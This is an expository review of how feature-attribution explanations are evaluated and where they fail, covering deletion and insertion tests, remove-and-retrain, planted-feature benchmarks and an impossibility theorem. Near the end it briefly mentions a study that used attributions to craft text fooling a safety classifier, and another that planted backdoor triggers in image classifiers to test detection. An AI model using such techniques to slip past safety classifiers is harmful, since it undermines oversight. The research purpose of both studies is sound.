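The Mahalanobis distance accounts for how much each number normally varies. Suppose the gradient norms of two layers both average 2 on training images, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, and do not vary together. If both norms are 2.5 for a new image, the first is 5 standard deviations from its average and the second is 0.5, so the distance is $\sqrt{5^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 5.02$.

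Gupta and colleagues want this confidence score to penalise regions whose gradients fluctuate under noise, but the formula averages the gradient norms over the runs, which removes most of the fluctuation. The rescaling also gives the most typical candidate in a batch a confidence of 1, even if every candidate is unlike the training data, so the score can rank regions but cannot show when all of them are unreliable.

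The table gives their results for a bird species classifier, with images divided into superpixels by the SLICO algorithm. "Before" is the existing greedy method and "after" includes the new confidence score.

| Images | Insertion, before | Insertion, after | Deletion, before | Deletion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar bird dataset | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.0272 | 0.0266 |
| Another set of North American birds | 0.523 | 0.556 | 0.0170 | 0.0163 |
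| Objects other than animals | 0.311 | 0.349 | 0.0256 | 0.0256 |
| Familiar birds with noise and distortions | 0.368 | 0.380 | 0.0176 | 0.0173 |

The existing method's insertion score was 28% lower on the other birds, 49% lower on the distorted images and 57% lower on the objects. The last two falls exceed the 40% given in the paper's text. The deletion score also fell in every case, but a lower deletion score is supposed to be an improvement.

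The insertion and deletion scores can fall together because both are probabilities. Suppose the model gives the class a probability of 0.9 for a familiar image with all regions visible, and revealing the regions in order gives an insertion score of 0.72. If distorting the image halves the model's probability at every stage, the 0.9 becomes 0.45 and the insertion score falls to 0.36. The deletion score also halves, although the ranking of the regions is exactly as good as before. Dividing each score by the probability for the same version of the image with all regions visible would remove this effect.

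Gupta and colleagues do not report the classifier's accuracy or its confidence on the shifted images. A less confident model would produce the same pattern, so without these figures the falls do not establish that the explanations got worse. For objects such as a sweet pepper, it is also unclear what a good explanation would be when the classifier can only identify birds.

Comparing two methods on the same images is fairer because the model's confidence on the intact images is the same for both. In this comparison, the new score improved insertion by 2% to 12%, but it did not close the gap between familiar and shifted images. Insertion on the distorted birds was still 48% lower than on the familiar ones, compared with 49% before. Dividing the image differently had a larger effect, as switching the existing method from a grid to SLICO superpixels raised insertion on the distorted birds from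 0.161 to 0.368.

They also tested GroundingDINO, a large model that finds objects in images from a text description. Insertion improved in all eight combinations of dataset and superpixel method, and more than doubled in two, but deletion got worse in seven. Revealing the new regions helped the model find an object more than revealing the old ones did, but removing them usually did less to stop the model from finding it. The rest of the image may have contained enough evidence, as in the earlier example where either of two patches was enough.

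### Under-represented groups

Rare inputs often describe people from groups with few training examples. Balagopalan and others (2022) compared the fidelity of explanations across protected groups in datasets from finance, healthcare, college admissions and criminal justice, and found significant differences between groups. Fidelity is how closely the simple model behind an explanation reproduces the outputs of the model it explains. Training methods designed for robustness reduced the gaps in some settings but not all, so they recommend telling users about the gaps that remain.

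Dai and others (2022) looked at fidelity, stability, consistency and the number of features in an explanation. They found that gaps were more likely when the model was complex and non-linear.

An overall figure can hide a gap between groups, just as it can hide poor calibration on rare inputs. A single simple model fitted to everyone tends to produce such a gap, because errors on a small group add little to the total error.

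High fidelity for a small group shows only that the explanation matches the classifier, and a different sample from the group might have produced a different classifier. Intervals across retrained models would capture this uncertainty if developers reported the interval widths separately for each group.

### Withholding the explanation

Shaikhina and colleagues describe a case, based on a real one, in which explanations of uncertain predictions did harm. A data scientist at an insurance company built several models to predict claims. In the attributions, past accidents appeared to lower the risk for some drivers. She found this implausible and discarded the models that used driving history, without checking how uncertain their predictions were for new customers, who had no such history. The model she chose instead rated more new customers as low risk, which created extra manual work, and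 she had to retire it early.

Zhu and colleagues propose using epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to decide what to show the user. When epistemic uncertainty is high, the software rejects the explanation and shows a message that the model lacks training. When epistemic uncertainty is low but aleatoric uncertainty is high, it shows a counterfactual, here the most similar training example with a different class. It shows feature scores only when both uncertainties are low.

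The last two steps are based on the idea that scores should be unstable where classes overlap, because a small change in the input can change the prediction, and that a counterfactual should also be close by there. They tested this on ten small tables with three ways of estimating uncertainty. To measure instability, they sampled 30 slightly altered copies of each input and took the largest change in SHAP scores relative to the change in the input.

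The benefit of leaving out inputs with high epistemic uncertainty depends on the estimator. With an estimate based on nearest neighbours, instability rose with aleatoric uncertainty on seven of the ten tabular datasets. Leaving out the 30% of inputs with the highest epistemic uncertainty raised this to nine. On a wine dataset, the correlation went from −0.31 to 0.52. With an estimate based on an ensemble of decision trees, leaving out the same share weakened the correlation on five datasets. On a breast-cancer dataset, it fell from 0.36 to 0.07.

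The support for counterfactuals comes partly from how the measure is defined. The nearest-neighbour estimate is high when an input's neighbours belong to different classes, so an example from another class must be close. With the ensemble estimate, which does not use distances directly, the relationship was weaker and had the opposite sign on two tables.

There is much less evidence for the withholding itself. Zhu and colleagues show how many explanations each threshold would reject, and illustrate the rule with two cases. One is a glass sample whose barium content and refractive index, the two features SHAP ranked as most important, were unlike those of the training samples. The other is an odd handwritten digit with a meaningless counterfactual. Zhu and colleagues do not measure whether the rejected explanations were worse on average than the ones they kept, and the rule needs that evidence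 to justify it.

If the uncertainty estimate is weak, the rule often withholds the wrong explanations. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people are in sparse regions, and the estimator flags 80% of them but also 10% of everyone else. The software then withholds 135 explanations, 95 of them for people outside sparse regions, and still shows ten that it should have withheld. If the people in sparse regions mostly belong to one minority, members of that group will usually get no explanation, while others usually will. This is a serious drawback where people need an explanation to contest a decision. Shaikhina and colleagues advise against relying on feature scores when the model is uncertain, but they prefer to show how uncertain the scores are rather than withhold them.

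The proposed message, that the prediction was made "because the model lacks training", is also too strong. A lack of similar examples is a reason to doubt the prediction, but it does not explain why the model chose one class over another. Telling the user that the model has seen few cases like this one would be more accurate.

The rule fails for $f$ and $g$. The two models agree on the row (1, 1), so epistemic uncertainty about the prediction is zero and the software shows the scores. A check on the scores themselves would reveal that they conflict. Both models give the two columns a combined score of 1, so the software could still report that total and withhold only how it is split between the columns.

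## Testing attributions without known right answers

Attribution methods often give conflicting scores for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5. It is hard to tell which scores to believe because nobody has a list of the features a large model used. It is easier to check whether the scores predict how the model's output changes when features are removed, so most tests do that instead.

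### Deletion and insertion

The deletion score used earlier is the area under a curve that shows the output as software removes the features from most to least important. If $R_k$ is the set of the $k$ top-ranked features, the score is

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{v(D\setminus R_{k-1}) + v(D\setminus R_k)}{2}.$$

A lower deletion score is better. To compute the insertion score, the software reveals the features in the same order and uses $v(R_k)$ in place of $v(D\setminus R_k)$, so a higher score is better. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed both scores so that a test would not depend on which features people think the model should use.

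Suppose a photograph has four patches, which show a cow's head, its body, grass and sky. The table gives the probability of "cow" as the software removes the patches in two orders.

| Order of removal | Intact | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, body, grass, sky | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Grass, sky, head, body | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.675 |

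The first ranking does better, as it should.

For text, researchers often test a single set $R$ of top-ranked words with two measures from the benchmark *ERASER* (2019):

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = v(D) - v(D\setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = v(D) - v(R).$$

If $R$ contains the head and body in the example, comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. A good set has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. *ERASER* also includes passages that people marked as evidence, but agreeing with them does not show that an attribution is faithful.

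### Marking the method with its own tool

All these tests mask the input, so missingness bias affects them as well as the attributions. Suppose a black square over the grass makes the cow photograph look like a crossword puzzle to the model, and the probability of "cow" drops to 0.1 and stays there. A ranking that puts the grass first then gets a deletion score of 0.2, which is better than the 0.35 for the ranking that starts with the head. A method can therefore score well by finding the patches whose masking disturbs the model most.

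Some methods search directly for the masks that score best. Gu and colleagues choose regions by the probability the model gives when it sees only those regions, then evaluate the ranking by insertion. In one example, a better starting set raised the insertion score from 0.772 to 0.889. This shows only that the search did better on its own objective.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues for deletion over insertion because deletion begins close to the original image, while insertion begins with a black one. The two tests can favour different methods. In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021), RISE scored between 0.44 and 0.55 on insertion for 2,000 ImageNet photographs, while occlusion scored between 0.12 and 0.15. Occlusion did worse than a random baseline in three of four comparisons. *Making Sense of Dependence* attributes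 RISE's success at insertion to its spread-out maps, which reveal useful secondary areas early. Another possible reason is that RISE computes its maps from half-hidden images, while occlusion hides only one patch at a time.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much of the loss in accuracy comes from the masking itself. They removed 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs at random, and the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs with 90% of the pixels missing reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there, but the ordinary network could not use it.

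Their remedy, ROAR (remove and retrain), makes the masked images familiar:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the attribution method.
2. Replace a top-ranked share of them, such as 50%, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from random starting weights on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall counts in the method's favour.

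Three gradient methods, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, did worse than a random ranking on three image datasets. They did no better than a filter that marks edges without using the model. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the image, did not help either. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that squares the gradients before averaging them and one that takes their variance, did far better than random.

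Retraining takes a lot of compute. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, for 2,700 in all. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 training runs to compare eight methods, so it ran the test on small CIFAR-10 images instead of ImageNet. Nobody could train a large language model from scratch thousands of times, although retraining only its fine-tuned weights would take less compute.

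The retrained network also differs from the one the attribution explains, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. In the two-column table, the correct occlusion scores for $f$ are 1 and 0 when masked columns are set to zero. If we remove the first column and retrain, the new model predicts perfectly from the second, so by ROAR's measure the top-ranked column is useless. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) make this objection in general form in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*

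The same problem affects the simulation that Hooker and colleagues use to support ROAR. They generated 16 columns containing different amounts of the same noise, and only four also contained the signal. They then removed the other twelve columns first, as the worst possible ranking would. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but when the model was retrained it held until all twelve were gone, which they count as a success for ROAR. But a linear model can use the twelve columns to subtract the noise from the other four, so the original model probably depended on them. The retrained model can cancel the noise by comparing the four remaining columns with each other. ROAR therefore measured which columns the task requires, and the test without retraining may have described the original model better.

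Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. This is a reasonable defence of ROAR's positive results. Its negative results, including the one for Integrated Gradients, are harder to interpret because redundant pixels could also produce them.

### Hiding the mask

Another weakness of ROAR is that the retrained network can learn from the mask. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a task in which the class is the side of the image where an object appears. A good attribution marks the object, so ROAR removes it and leaves a visible hole. The retrained network predicts the class from the hole's position, so accuracy stays high and the good attribution gets a bad score.

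They express this with mutual information. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the image after filling, then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid x').$$

The left side of the equation determines how accurate a retrained network can be. Ideally, it would depend only on the first term on the right, the class information in the remaining pixel values. In the example, that term is zero. Because the hole is equally likely to be on either side, the mask contains $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats of information about the class. If the hole is visible in $x'$, the last term is zero and the 0.69 remains. If the hole could not be located from $x'$, the last term would also be 0.69 and cancel it.

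Their method, ROAD (remove and debias), therefore fills the removed pixels with values estimated from their neighbours plus random noise, which makes the mask hard to detect. They found that skipping retraining then changed the results little and saved up to 99% of the computation. ROAD also removed an inconsistency in earlier tests, which ranked Integrated Gradients and two of its variants differently depending on whether the most or the least relevant pixels were removed first.

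A test can give consistent results and still be biased. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias toward blurry heat maps in both ROAR and ROAD. Blurring a finished heat map cannot add information about the model, so a test that rewards blurring is measuring something other than faithfulness.

A developer who deploys the mask-trained model does not need a surrogate. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) applies mask training to RoBERTa and reports no loss of performance on 16 datasets, but RoBERTa is a fairly small model.

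*F-Fidelity* (2024) proposes another measure designed to withstand unfamiliar inputs. It tests the measure by adding increasing amounts of random noise to an attribution method's scores, so that the correct order of the resulting versions is known. On images, text and time series, the new measure recovered this order better than earlier ones did. Doing so is a useful minimum requirement, but real methods differ in systematic ways, and a measure that detects added noise may still rank the worse of two noise-free methods higher.

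### Building the answer into the data

Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by making the right answer known. They gave bird photographs random labels and then altered only those labelled positive, for example by adding a watermark. The birds themselves no longer predicted anything, so a network with high accuracy had to be using the alteration. They then measured the share of the total attribution that fell inside the altered area $A$:

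$$\frac{\sum_{i\in A}|\phi_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}|\phi_i|}.$$

The share of attribution that falls on the altered area of an image should be close to 100%. The researchers trained 100 networks, of which about 70 exceeded 95% accuracy, and tested five methods on those. None consistently reached 100%. SHAP did best, with an average share of 69% when the altered area covered 40% of the image; random scores would give 40%. Results also depended on the type of alteration, and the methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. A network may classify an image as negative because it has no watermark, which is difficult to show on a heat map.

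Attention scores did worse on text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The model was over 97% accurate, so it was clearly using the articles. Yet the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, while making up 7.9% of the words. Models that first select a few words and then classify from those alone did much better, but when only some of the articles in a text were connected with the label, they also picked ones that were not.

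Planting a feature does not guarantee that a model uses it. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) earlier placed objects on backgrounds to control how important each should be. Zhou and colleagues object that if the background predicts the label perfectly, a network could rely on it alone, and then the object deserves no credit. They use random labels to prevent this.

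*FunnyBirds* (2023) uses computer-generated birds, with 50,000 training images and 500 test images of 50 invented species. Each bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, and the software can draw it with any one of these parts missing. Removing a part this way doesn't leave a black square in the image. It also can't turn the bird into another species, because every species has all five parts. A bird without a beak could still be unfamiliar to a classifier trained only on complete birds.

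In 2018, Adebayo and others replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and checked whether the heat maps changed. The maps from plain gradients did, but those from Guided Backprop stayed much the same when the upper layers were random, so they could not have depended much on what those layers had learned. Passing this test does not show that a method is correct, because its scores can change with the weights and still be wrong.

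Zhou and colleagues used ResNet-34 for images and small networks for text, so their figures may not apply to large models. ContextCite's experiment with planted instructions is a similar but easier test for language models. A developer can run a more relevant version by fine-tuning a copy of the model on random labels with a planted feature. Zhou and colleagues recommend this kind of test before anyone relies on an attribution method.

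### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied a common way of reading the scores. People often assume that a positive score means that raising the feature would raise the output, and that a score of zero means that the feature has no effect. The theorem shows that neither inference is safe for any method that meets two conditions:

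- The scores add up to the output minus the average output for the reference inputs.
- If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each score depends only on that feature's own function.

Integrated Gradients and the standard version of SHAP meet both conditions. The theorem also assumes that some reference values lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the family of possible models includes piecewise linear functions with a few pieces. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy the last assumption.

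The problem appears even in a model with one feature. If the input is 1 and the reference is 0, the score must be $f(1) - f(0)$.

| Model | $f(0)$ | $f(1)$ | Score | Effect of raising the feature just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a straight line | 0 | 1 | 1 | output rises |
| B: rises to 1.5 at 0.5, then falls | 0 | 1 | 1 | output falls |
| C: falls to 0.8 at 0.8, then rises | 1 | 1 | 0 | output rises |

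A and B have the same score and respond in opposite ways. A and C are identical from 0.8 upwards but have different scores. For any rule that relies only on the score, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

where sensitivity and specificity are the rule's worst-case chances of recognising each of two behaviours, such as falling and rising. A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule can guarantee more.

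More training data would not solve this problem. The risk of death is high at very low and very high body weights, so an accurate model would also have a bend like the one in C. The score compares two distant points and contains no information about the slope at either.

The guarantee concerns the worst case, and scores might be more reliable on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained small networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether scores revealed the direction of a feature's effect and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images, where each feature was a single pixel. Single pixels are hard for any method, and larger patches might give better results.

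SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both of the theorem's conditions, contrary to Sarpong and Commey's summary of it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorem limits what a user can infer from the scores, but it does not show that they divide $f(1) - f(0)$ incorrectly. People also use the scores to draw further conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials whose authors concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain entry criteria had no effect on survival.

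The theorem does not cover occlusion, whose scores need not add up to any particular total. It also does not cover conditional Shapley values in general, because they give the unused column in the two-column table a score of 0.5, which breaks the second condition. With a single feature, however, they give the same scores as in the table above and are misleading in the same way.

Several options remain. All the usual methods identify a linear model correctly, and a gradient correctly describes very small changes. For larger changes, the user can simply run the model on many altered inputs. If the output changes by at most $L$ times the change in the feature, $n$ random trials within a distance $\delta$ will detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with a probability of

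$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n.$$

For $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each trial has a 40% chance of success, so five trials have a 92% chance of detecting the effect. Testing ten features that can change together takes roughly 20,000 trials. Direct testing is therefore practical for one specific question about one or two features, but much less so for an open search.

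### Similar to whom?

Many researchers also want attributions to be robust, meaning that similar inputs should get similar scores. The usual test adds slight noise to an image and compares the two heat maps. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that two images can look alike to a person while the model treats them quite differently. In one of their examples, the network misclassified about half of the copies with noise of at most 0.05 per pixel, and 85% with noise of 0.06. If the prediction changes, the explanation should change too, so a test that penalises this counts a weakness of the network against the attribution method.

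One proposed measure treats two inputs as similar only if they are close together and their logits for the predicted class are also close. For each image, a generative network is trained to produce such neighbours, and the distance between the attributions is then averaged. This measure ranked the attribution methods in the same order for well-trained and badly trained networks, whereas older measures often changed the order. The networks were small, and the largest images were chest X-rays of 224 by 224 pixels.

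The new definition improves on using noise alone, but a model can give the same output for different reasons. In the earlier example, where either of two patches is enough, one image might show only the first patch clearly and another only the second. The model gives both 0.9, but a faithful attribution should differ between them. Kiourti and colleagues found a hint of this conflict between robustness and faithfulness. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, while Integrated Gradients was less robust and had higher fidelity. Their fidelity test removes pixels, so it has the weaknesses of other masking tests.

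Whether two cases look similar to a person still matters when the explanation is for someone affected by the decision. Two loan applicants with almost identical records will reasonably ask why they received different reasons. If the model does treat them differently, a smoother attribution would hide the fault they noticed.

### Finding faults

Some researchers would skip these measures and judge attributions by whether they help people find faults in models. Ribeiro and colleagues reported an early success with a classifier they had deliberately trained to recognise wolves by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before seeing LIME's explanations and only 3 did afterwards. In 2022 Ziegler and others used word-level attributions to help people write text that fooled a safety classifier, but this took a lot of human effort and they doubted it would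 scale.

Other results are less encouraging. Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations helped people predict a model's output, and found a clear benefit from LIME on tabular data but not on text. Casper and others (2023) planted triggers, small patterns that force a particular answer, in image classifiers and compared the maps from 16 attribution methods with the trigger's true location. Most methods matched the location better than an edge filter did, but only one consistently matched it better than a blank map. This measure is strict in one respect, since a map that marks only part of a trigger, along with some background, could still alert a person to it. But a map that marked a single correct pixel and nothing else would have beaten the blank one.

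None of these studies settles whether attributions find faults that people would miss by looking through the model's mistakes on ordinary test images. That comparison matters because looking through mistakes takes little effort and requires no masking. A practical advantage of this standard is that people can check a suspected fault directly. If a heat map suggests that a classifier relies on snow, a developer can test the classifier on photographs of wolves on grass and dogs in snow, and the result will not depend on the heat map. A map that shows nothing suspicious gives the developer nothing specific to test, and the planted watermarks that went undetected are a reason not to conclude from such a map that the model has no faults.
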